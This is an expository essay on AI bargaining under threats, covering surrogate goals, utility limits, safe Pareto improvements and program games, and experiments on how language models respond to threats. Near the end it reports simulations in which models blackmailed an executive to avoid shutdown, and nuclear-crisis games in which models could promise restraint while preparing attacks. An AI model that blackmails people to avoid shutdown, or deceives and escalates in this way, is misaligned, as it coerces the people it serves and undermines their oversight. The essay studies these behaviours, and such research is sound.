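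Stuart Armstrong suggested a utility function with the same purpose, which assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which combinations of outcomes are possible, the world turns out well whether someone maximises or minimises this function. But an AI with these values would be indifferent among all other outcomes, so it would be poorly suited to practical tasks such as running a hospital.

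### Cutting off the worst outcomes

Armstrong's other proposal, in *Change utility, reduce extortion*, changes how much an AI minds the outcomes it already cares about. The designers estimate the worst outcome that could realistically happen without any agent deliberately trying to make things bad. The AI then treats anything worse as exactly that bad.

Suppose Bob sets his limit at a loss of 300, and Alice threatens a harm of 1,000 that she has a 30 per cent chance of carrying out. The limit reduces the most he would pay to prevent it from 300 to 90. Bob's earlier ceiling of 100 on his concern for others also left him unmoved by large earthquakes. Armstrong instead sets the limit at a level worse than any outcome that accident or neglect is likely to produce, so it should seldom affect the AI's ordinary decisions.

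A flat limit has two disadvantages. If Bob's losses exceed 300, he still wants to bring them back below the limit, but he doesn't care whether he loses 400 or 900. And if a harm of 1,000 is no harder for Alice to inflict than one of 300, she has no reason to stop at 300. Armstrong therefore offers a second version, in which an outcome exactly at the limit counts as the worst of all, while outcomes beyond it are still ranked by how bad they are. Alice would then get the most leverage by threatening a harm of exactly 300.

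This limit is easier for Alice to believe than a surrogate goal, since Bob doesn't claim a strange new fear. But if she carries out the threat, somebody still suffers a real harm of 300. The limit also reduces her payment under Nash's rule from 495 to 145, which gives her a reason to punish Bob for adopting it, and that punishment would harm his real goals.

Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a lower limit doesn't stop an extortionist from threatening an AI's gains. If the AI can gain without limit, she can threaten to prevent those gains, or wait until it has gained a great deal and then threaten to take everything away. An upper limit would help, but Armstrong didn't want one because the AI would then stop pursuing further improvements.

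### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the AI

Yudkowsky himself preferred a design that never represents the worst outcomes. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an AI's effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone. He holds that a design should be very different from any design that would pose such a risk, so that no single mistake could turn it into one.

An AI that contains an exact description of human values, V, breaks this rule. If a cosmic ray reversed one sign in its code, it would pursue −V, the worst future by human standards. Extortion could have a similar effect without a hardware fault. An AI that knows the minimum of V and isn't immune to threats also shows extortionists which threat would work best.

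Yudkowsky therefore proposes that early systems do limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that their operators haven't approved. The operators would label death and everything worse than death as "bad", without ranking them. Reversing the system's goals could still kill everyone, but the system would lack the information needed to find anything worse. For the same reason, he thinks designers shouldn't try to teach early systems human values in general.

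Readers of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the essay, raised two objections. The first is that such a system won't care which outcome happens if events force it to choose between a catastrophe that kills everyone and a worse one, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who is begging to die. The second is that values are mostly comparisons. To learn that someone wants to be free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain, so it is unclear how it could learn what people want without also learning what they dread. Yudkowsky's single label partly addresses this second objection, though he accepts that a system might still work out the missing distinctions from its other examples.

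This approach protects the AI better than the people it serves. Alice may know what the AI's owner dreads, and if the AI won't respond to threats of suffering, she can threaten the owner directly. It would also be unsafe to let the AI negotiate on the owner's behalf, because it might accept a small risk of extreme suffering as readily as the same risk of a painless death.

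## Safe Pareto improvements

With a surrogate goal, a target bargains as before, but carrying out a threat does less damage. Two parties can do something similar when both make demands. In the earlier dispute over territory worth 100, the first country had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and war was worth 50 to it and 30 to the second country. Suppose they agree to draw lots whenever they would otherwise fight, with 60 of the 100 tickets going to the first country. The draw is worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second. They have to agree on the odds and honour the result, but they don't have to agree on a fair division or on how likely war was.

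The idea may have old precedents. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, mentions single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him, though he adds that the comparison has important limits.

To define the idea formally, let p be a profile of strategies, one for each party, and let Uᵢ(p) be what party i gets when everyone follows p. A safe Pareto improvement on a set P of profiles is a transformation f that turns each p into a new profile f(p) such that

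Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) also require that at least one party be strictly better off for at least one p.

An ordinary Pareto improvement only has to beat the outcome that people expect, and they may expect different things. In the earlier game of Chicken, a coin toss to decide who swerves was worth 2 to each driver. But a driver who is 99 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 3.95 from going straight, so he rejects the coin toss. If both drivers are that sure, both go straight and crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers might pretend to be confident to get better terms. A safe improvement avoids disagreement about what to expect because it beats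 each possible outcome separately.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) introduced the formal theory with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have found oil in the desert between them. Each country can claim the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair.

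| | Bobbesia claims, army | Bobbesia yields, army | Bobbesia claims, no army | Bobbesia yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland yields, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland claims, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries claim the desert with an army, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. If neither has one, both can claim the desert by sending their leaders, and nobody gets hurt. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a version of Chicken.

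Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. It doesn't know what the commission will do and doesn't try to guess. Instead, the two parliaments agree to change the commissions' instructions. Each commission may now choose only between the two moves without an army, and its parliament rewards it according to this table:

| | Bobbesia's commission claims | Bobbesia's commission yields |
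|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland's commission claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland's commission yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, including −3 each if their claims clash. But a clash without armies is worth 1 to each country, so wherever the commissions would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before. Both commissions in effect have a surrogate goal, since they want to avoid a harmless clash as much as a war.

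The gain is larger when the commissions are more aggressive. If each would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, and if each would have claimed it half the time, from 0 to 1. Both countries gain in either case, so the parliaments don't need to know how aggressive the commissions are.

They do need two assumptions about their commissions. The first is that a commission never chooses a move if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing such inferior moves doesn't affect how it plays the rest of the game. The second is that the commissions play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the moves and rescaling each side's utilities makes their payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining commissions that look up every game in a handbook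 with one page for each structure.

Real delegates may not fit these assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the first becomes implausible if delegates can make their own commitments or play the game repeatedly. The second doesn't account for what the moves mean. A commission that would hesitate to send soldiers to their deaths might be bolder when risking only its own bonus, even if the same payoff table determines the bonus. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the description of the game should include any context that matters, but they don't formalize this.

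Sometimes one player can make a safe improvement alone. In the Temptation Game, the first player can exploit a shared arrangement or refrain, and the second can guard against her or trust her. By default, she exploits and he guards, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. If she binds her delegate to refrain, he does better to trust her, and they get 4 each.

The safety requirement rules out some deals that both players would prefer in advance. In another example, the default outcome gives one player 4 and the other 0, and each player is equally likely to get the 4. Both average 2, so if they trust those odds, they would prefer a guaranteed 3 each. But this isn't a safe improvement, because whichever player would have gotten 4 by default loses 1.

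### Programs that read each other

If Aliceland simply told its commission to leave the army at home, Bobbesia would gain by invading, so the instructions have to be conditional. Program games allow this because each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move, as in the pair of programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. Aliceland's instruction could be "if Bobbesia's instructions are analogous to these, play the harmless version, and otherwise invade". If Bobbesia sends its army anyway, that army meets Aliceland's, and Bobbesia gets 0 at best.

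Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be part of a Nash equilibrium of such a game, provided that the default play gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold her to. They suggest building the game with human agents whose contracts refer to one another, or with programs on a blockchain.

But program games usually have many equilibria, so players who each aim for an equilibrium may aim for different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask what a player would choose given her own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other programs. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2, and both get 1 from slot 3. If they don't meet, both get 0. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, each insists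 on its owner's favourite slot and the owners don't meet.

A renegotiation program keeps the original program as its default. It computes what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default. The assistants could both propose slot 3 in place of a clash, and each owner would then get 1 instead of 0.

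In a higher-stakes example from DiGiovanni, Alice's and Bob's AI systems are bargaining over the values of a more powerful successor. Alice's program demands an 80 per cent share for her values and sets off a doomsday device if Bob's refuses. Bob's program demands 50 per cent whatever happens, so running the two programs as written sets off the device.

The renegotiation versions still demand 80 and 50 per cent. But if the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes that the two sides try to take over without any doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, both sides do so. The struggle for control could still be terrible, and Alice is no more reasonable than before, since she would still set off the device against an opponent without a renegotiation program.

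### Choosing among improvements

This works only if both sides propose the same improvement, and they may prefer different ones. Suppose the two countries had another way to send their leaders, under which a clash would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this improvement, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Both want to avoid war, but they would have to bargain again over how to do it.

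Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whatever safe improvement the other proposes. In bargaining problems like this one, any improvement that can't be safely improved further eliminates the war, so even a player with no say in the choice usually benefits. Two players who both do this would still need a rule for what to do when they meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of a clash. Suppose the first assistant will accept slot 1 and anything no better than slot 1 for either owner, and the second will accept slot 2 and anything no better than slot 2 for either owner. Slot 3 is in both sets, because it gives each owner a payoff of only 1. If the second assistant were also willing to accept slot 1, the first would get its favourite.

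The sets can depend on the other program. An assistant can therefore offer slot 3 only to an opponent that would never have agreed to slot 1, so it doesn't give up a better deal by making the offer. The two sides also need a rule for picking an outcome when their sets have several in common. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule doesn't create another conflict, because players can get the same results under any such rule by adjusting their sets.

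They prove that, under certain conditions, each player will want a program that guarantees her at least the lowest payoff she gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. They call this payoff the Pareto meet minimum, and in the scheduling game it is 1 for each owner. DiGiovanni writes that the result leaves no agent worse off "than if they'd fully conceded to the others' demands".

If Alice can demand only 40, the bound for her threat is −40 for Bob and 0 for her. If Bob refuses to pay, he could destroy 40 of his own money in place of the harm she threatened. He would then lose 40 instead of 100, and she would lose nothing instead of 10. This gives him no new reason to refuse, because he loses 40 whether he refuses or pays. If she could demand everything he owns, the guarantee would be worth much less, because full concession would mean losing everything.

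If Bob offered even more, so that his fallback left Alice with more than she could have had by giving way, she would have a reason to hold out for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their bound is tight, because some beliefs give players no incentive to accept improvements beyond it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly. It also assumes that they prefer the more accommodating of two programs when both look equally good. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument seems to hold when one side commits first, but he and his colleagues still need to check this.

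The least secure condition is that each player must be certain the other won't respond to an offer of a fallback by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni argues that Alice can withhold the fallback from anyone who does, so Bob would defeat his own purpose by bargaining harder.

DiGiovanni reports two objections to this defence. First, Bob may consider only whether Alice uses safe improvements at all, and bargain harder with everyone who does. Second, the published program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general type of program, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix the second problem, but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

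### Demanding more because conflict is cheaper

Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals applies to safe Pareto improvements in general. Someone who knows that such an improvement will be made may choose a more aggressive original strategy, just as an insured driver may take more risks.

The fallback for Alice's threat shows how serious this can be. Without it, she threatens Bob only if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that he will pay. With it, she loses nothing when he refuses, so any chance of payment is enough. The fallback helps them both once she has threatened him. But if Bob never pays and she would have left him alone without the fallback, it makes him lose 40 instead of nothing.

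Before he takes part, Bob should therefore look at how Alice decides what to demand. DiGiovanni proposes two standards. Under participation independence, her demands are the same as they would have been if Bob hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as they would have been if she had known, before choosing them, that he wouldn't take part.

The difference matters if Alice chooses her demands early. Suppose she expects most people to accept the fallback, so she builds a machine that threatens everybody. It threatens Bob whether or not he takes part, which satisfies participation independence. Given that threat, Bob is better off accepting the fallback. But if Alice had known he would refuse it, she would not have aimed the machine at him, so she violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni's own example is an agent that demands 60 per cent of a pie from everyone,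 but would have demanded only 50 if it had known its counterpart wouldn't take part.

The argument for participation independence is that if Alice satisfies it, Bob's bargaining position is no worse when he agrees than when he refuses. DiGiovanni finds the case for the stronger standard less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The stronger standard would at least prevent more fights with people who turn out not to use safe improvements, because Alice's demands would be no higher than if she had expected to meet such people.

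It is also harder to satisfy. Oesterheld, quoted by DiGiovanni, worries about someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI in twenty years and meanwhile makes many decisions differently because they know the AI will have a surrogate goal. None of their demands might look inflated on its own, and an opponent could hardly work out what they would have done without the plan.

Even the weaker standard requires Bob to know what Alice would have done in a situation that didn't arise. He can learn this from a program if he can read all of it, but he may not be able to learn it from a person, a company or a very complex AI system. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might be easier to verify, because Bob would only need to see that Alice had changed her AI's goals and left the bargaining to it. He treats this as an open question.

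### Better than which alternatives?

DiGiovanni also discusses what Oesterheld calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. In the Demand Game, the harmless version is at least as good as letting the commissions play the real game, however they would have played it, but it may not be better than everything else the parliaments could do. For instance, if Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will yield, it might prefer to order an invasion outright.

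By definition, f(p) beats p for every p in the set P, but f(p) need not beat some other profile q, which might not be in P. Calling p the "default" doesn't give anyone a reason to consider only p and f(p).

One way to narrow the gap is to find a transformation that works for any programs the players might submit, including "always invade". Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this, since a player can put any strategy inside one. She still has to prefer the version with renegotiation, and whether she does depends on the conditions about beliefs. Another way is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal before it considers any other commitments, which helps only if it hasn't already made the important commitments.

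### Improvements without altered goals

Aliceland may find it hard to check how Bobbesia really rewards its commission, so recent papers reduce how much the parties have to trust each other's delegates. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. Across three settings, it gives efficient ways to tell whether a safe improvement exists in some cases and proves that other cases are computationally hard.

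One tool for safe Pareto improvements is the token game, whose moves mean nothing in themselves. Each player writes a word on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers together, then do what they promised to do for that pair of words. The players keep their own goals, and everyone can see afterwards whether they kept their promises.

In the 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players promise payments to each other. Their example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra move, Concede. This move gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. The second driver would never choose it on her own, because swerving always gives her more.

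| What the players choose | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second player concedes in the real game and the first pays her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", a random device makes them both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5, so the two games are isomorphic and the players should play them the same way.

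The outcome must still be bad for both players if both dare, because they now face the real payoffs themselves and have no delegates with altered goals. Otherwise, they would have a reason to dare more often. Promises to burn money can likewise make an improvement possible, because the players sometimes need to make an outcome worse than it could be to keep the incentives of the original game.

This also limits what token games can do. In the earlier Chicken game, the winner got 5 and the loser −1, and their total of 4 was already the largest possible. Even with payments, neither driver could do better without the other doing worse, so a safe improvement has to leave both payoffs as they are. The rule linking old payoffs to new ones is a straight line, so if it leaves 5 and −1 unchanged, it also leaves the crash payoff of −100 unchanged. Delegates with altered goals could avoid the crash,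 provided the drivers can win their friends' admiration without a real risk of death.

The players can get around the limit by betting with outsiders. They create a contract that pays according to the result of the token game and sell it to a third party. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this makes a safe improvement possible in almost every game in which one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. The outsider then has to judge the contract's value, presumably by estimating how the players will behave.

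Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods on randomly generated games. Their extensions, especially payments, produced safe improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Random games allow a fair comparison of the methods, but real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the results don't show how often people or AI systems could use these methods.

Someone outside a game can use the same reasoning to decide which game others should play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra move that no sensible player would choose, the second lacks that move, and the third changes every payoff x in the second to 2x + 4. If the two players would play all three versions the same way, each gets more in the third than in the first, whichever moves they choose.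 An arbitrator could therefore prefer the third without predicting who will swerve.

Such comparisons can take a lot of computation. In their first paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding a safe improvement under their two assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The 2025 paper finds that the problem is similarly hard when any assumptions about how games correspond are allowed. Under natural assumptions, however, a few simple rules of inference, which can be applied efficiently, are enough to find every safe improvement that follows from those assumptions.

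### Decisions that could rule these methods out

If these methods help everyone, we might expect advanced AI systems to discover and use them without any special effort. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni considers this likely, but not overwhelmingly so. An early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a decision that later systems can't undo. Conflict could also break out before anyone has put a safe improvement in place.

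Some mistakes would remove other parties' reasons to agree. For instance, if a developer fixes its system's demands before giving the system a surrogate goal, others may suspect that the demands are too high and refuse to take part. Waiting could also be a mistake, because safe improvements may be harder to arrange once one side has committed. But hurrying to commit can leave agents with incompatible demands, and the theory doesn't yet show which danger is greater.

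Another kind would leave a system willing but unable to use a safe improvement. In DiGiovanni's example, developers sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, and the surviving system can't adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be optimistic, because the AI would have to decide for itself that nobody could be reached and that the new goal was a harmless surrogate. A system with bad judgement could get either decision wrong, and one with bad intentions could abuse the exception.

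DiGiovanni's main request in the agenda is more modest. He wants AI developers to keep the option open where doing so takes little effort, perhaps with a short checklist of decisions that could rule it out. He accepts that this advice could backfire, for example by making AI systems so wary of commitments that they delay the ones a safe improvement needs.

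## How language-model agents handle threats

Designers can use a surrogate goal only if they can get an AI system to act on it. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on this, using language models. The harmless threat in their tests was to burn money, as in the earlier example of the hostile adverts.

### Threats to burn money

In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo phones David, a restaurant owner, and demands that he buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend a stated sum on spreading damaging rumours about his business if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate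 goal should concede to the ordinary and surrogate threats equally often and ignore the pointless one.

GPT-4 wrote 101 of these scenarios. People reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In 69, carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, for instance because it involves violence or lies. In the other 32, it would only cost the target money.

In early trials, some models seemed never to concede to threats. That makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, because a model that always refuses already treats threats against the surrogate goal like ordinary threats. Other models conceded to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this comes from the models' training text. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has some reason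 to mind.

They therefore rewrote the prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each task, to tell models to maximise expected utility for the user alone, ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user, and always give in to highly effective ones. The models' responses then varied enough for the experiment to work. But the concession rates partly reflect these instructions, so they are poor evidence of how often the models would give in without them. One of the prompt's examples of an effective threat is an employee saying he will join a competitor unless he gets a reasonable raise. By the cost test, that may not be a threat, since he might be better off in the new job.

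### Prompting, training and translation

The simplest way to give the model the surrogate goal was to add an instruction to its prompt. The model was to treat a threatener who burns $1,000 of their own money exactly like one who spends $1,000 to harm the user.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In the most direct version, they collected GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching threats to burn money, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than using answers from GPT-4, a more powerful model.

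The third method splits the task into three steps. The model first checks whether a text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, an author's threat to burn $500,000 unless a publisher spends $300,000 more on promotion becomes a threat to leave the publisher. The model then responds to the rewritten text using its usual prompt. Because that text contains only an ordinary threat, any systematic error must come from the detection or the rewriting.

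To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled each model's response to each threat 20 times. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model concedes to the ordinary threat in a scenario, and q the probability that the modified model concedes to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of

(q − p)²

over all the scenarios. They couldn't observe p and q directly, and simply using the observed frequencies would exaggerate the error. Suppose a model concedes to both threats exactly half the time, so that the true error is zero. In two sets of 20 samples, the observed frequencies will usually differ by chance, and the squared difference will average 0.025. That looks like an error of 16 percentage points. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the chance variation, s²/20 for each set of samples, where s² is the sample variance. As a result, some of their error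 estimates are slightly negative.

An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points between p and q. But a model that got one scenario in a thousand completely wrong and the rest exactly right would have the same error. Such a model could be much worse for someone relying on the surrogate goal to prevent a rare disaster.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
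|---|---|---|---|
| Treats surrogate threats like ordinary ones | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Leaves responses to ordinary threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Avoids conceding more to pointless threats | Depends on the model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
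| Effect on tests of general ability | Sometimes harmful | Little or none | Little or none |

The three-step method looks best overall because it changes the least in other situations. It failed on GPT-3.5, though. The model refused to rewrite threats so often that Oesterheld and colleagues got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which makes fine-tuning hard to compare with the basic three-step method on the same model. They also compared every method with the same set of default answers, so any fluke in those answers affects all the results.

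### Side effects

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate goal changed behaviour when nobody was making a threat, using another 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn. The fire would be an accident in 950 of these, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. Such situations are unusual, but an exaggerated fear of burning money would be most likely to show in them. When the model gave no written reasoning, the simple prompt changed its behaviour by more than 10 points, which Oesterheld and colleagues think would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

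The simple prompt clearly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, mostly because it refused more questions. The scores of GPT-4, which had similar abilities, were unaffected. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness.

Another test checked whether the surrogate goal had changed the models' attitudes, by asking whether they agreed with statements about topics such as seeking power or deferring to authority. The methods had little effect on the answers. But the models refused so many questions that only 197 of about 2,200 statements could be compared across all of them. Of those, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about acquiring wealth, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

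These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes in spotting and rewriting threats. But with the simple prompt, it might more readily recognize that burning money doesn't hurt the user, and use that as a reason not to follow the instruction.

Each model in the experiment faces a threat that someone has already chosen, so the results also can't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest letting other agents try to extract resources from a model and comparing how much they get with each kind of threat. The standard scenarios also word threats more plainly than real threateners probably would. Oesterheld and colleagues prepared versions with veiled or aggressive threats, and others in which the threatener argues that the user should care about burning money,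 but didn't use them in their reported results.

### Models that blackmail

Language models can make threats as well as receive them. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports simulations from 2025 in which models could prevent their own shutdown through blackmail. According to Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 16 models harmless business goals in fictional workplaces and let them act without supervision. In the blackmail scenario, an executive planned to shut the model down, and the model had information about an indiscretion of his.

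Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic notes that the models acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning but still used blackmail.

The scenario left the models few alternatives. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains that the models were told the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds. The rates therefore measure how often the models used blackmail when it was an obvious way to avoid failure, not how often they would choose it over a polite objection that might work.

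According to the same article, the researchers counted a response as blackmail only if another model judged it to be attempted blackmail and an automated check found the right email address and threatening words. These checks show that a model sent a threat, but not that it would have carried it out if the executive had refused. Once the shutdown was certain, revealing the indiscretion would no longer have protected the model or its goal. Backward induction would therefore lead the executive to doubt the threat, unless the model had arranged for the message to go out automatically or wanted to hurt him anyway. Even so, an empty threat can frighten someone into conceding, and people have little experience judging whether an AI system's threat is empty.

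### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a setting where both sides could threaten and retaliate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The action didn't have to match the signal, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

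Payne found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides were highly credible, conflict sped up instead of stopping, much as two drivers in Chicken crash if both have committed to going straight. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The results depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. When the two played each other, Claude won all three games without deadlines and lost all three with them. If they were evenly matched, a split this complete, in either direction, would happen about one time in 32. But six games is a very small sample, and the deadlines came with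 particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain the difference.

The assigned roles may also have affected the results. The simulation gave the models profiles loosely based on the Cold War and described one country's leadership as tolerant of risk. A model that escalated in that role may have been playing the character well. If so, it could also escalate in a similar role in a real crisis, but the results are a poor guide to how it would handle a contract dispute.

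### Tests of ordinary bargaining

Most evaluations of AI bargaining involve prices and trades, not threats. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), players traded coloured chips whose value to each player was private. The study compared 216 people, language-model agents, and specialised Bayesian agents, which update probabilities as they learn. All three groups started with the same random sets of chips. The Bayesian agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals.

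Some lost trades are unavoidable in such games, however skilled the players. The study cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that, when the parties have private information, no bargaining procedure can in general both make honesty worthwhile and secure every beneficial trade. An evaluation that counted every failed deal as a mistake would therefore be too harsh.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) introduces AgoraBench, a set of tests in which models haggle over products such as cameras and drones. The tests include monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation, which earlier datasets largely left out. Even a monopolist's high price isn't a threat under the subtraction baseline, so skill at haggling may not carry over to dealing with someone who will cause harm.

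Bargaining behaviour also varies between models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that, in classic economic games, GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to changes in incentives. The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff. A target that barely responds to incentives may give in when threatened with a trivial harm or refuse when threatened with a terrible one. A target that maximises its payoff one decision at a time is vulnerable to any threatener who can commit to carrying out the threat.

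The Center on Long-Term Risk plans evaluations that bear more directly on threats and commitment. In its 2026 agenda, it proposes to look for cases in which models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to reason clearly about such improvements when they matter. It gives no results from these evaluations, but reports from informal experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of explanation.

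According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how well findings from today's models will apply to later ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to share examples of failures with safety teams at AI companies. It is also developing a separate benchmark of how well models can do research on the subject, which it plans to keep internal for now so that companies don't use it as a training target.

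### From answers to policies

Refusal policies and surrogate goals both depend on Alice predicting Bob's response. A model's answers in a set of scenarios are some evidence of how it will respond, but they are far from a policy that another agent could rely on.

Models' answers are partly random, which makes their rate of conceding hard to measure. If a model refuses the same threat 20 times out of 20, its true rate of conceding could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is below the one in five that would make Alice's usual threat worthwhile. But if she would lose only 1 by carrying it out, a rate of one in 41 would be enough, and it would take about 120 refusals in a row to show that the model's rate is lower.

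Random concessions aren't necessarily a fault, since the partial refusal described earlier requires randomness. But under that rule, Bob concedes less often as the demand grows or as the threatener's own loss shrinks. The surrogate-goal experiment doesn't show that the models' concession rates follow this pattern. Researchers could test for it by changing the sums of money in the scenarios one at a time.

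The answers also depend on the wording of the prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues changed how often models conceded by rewriting their instructions, and an owner could quickly do the same. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. If a small change in framing can alter the response, hundreds of tests with one wording are weak evidence of how a model will respond to the next threat, which will be worded differently.

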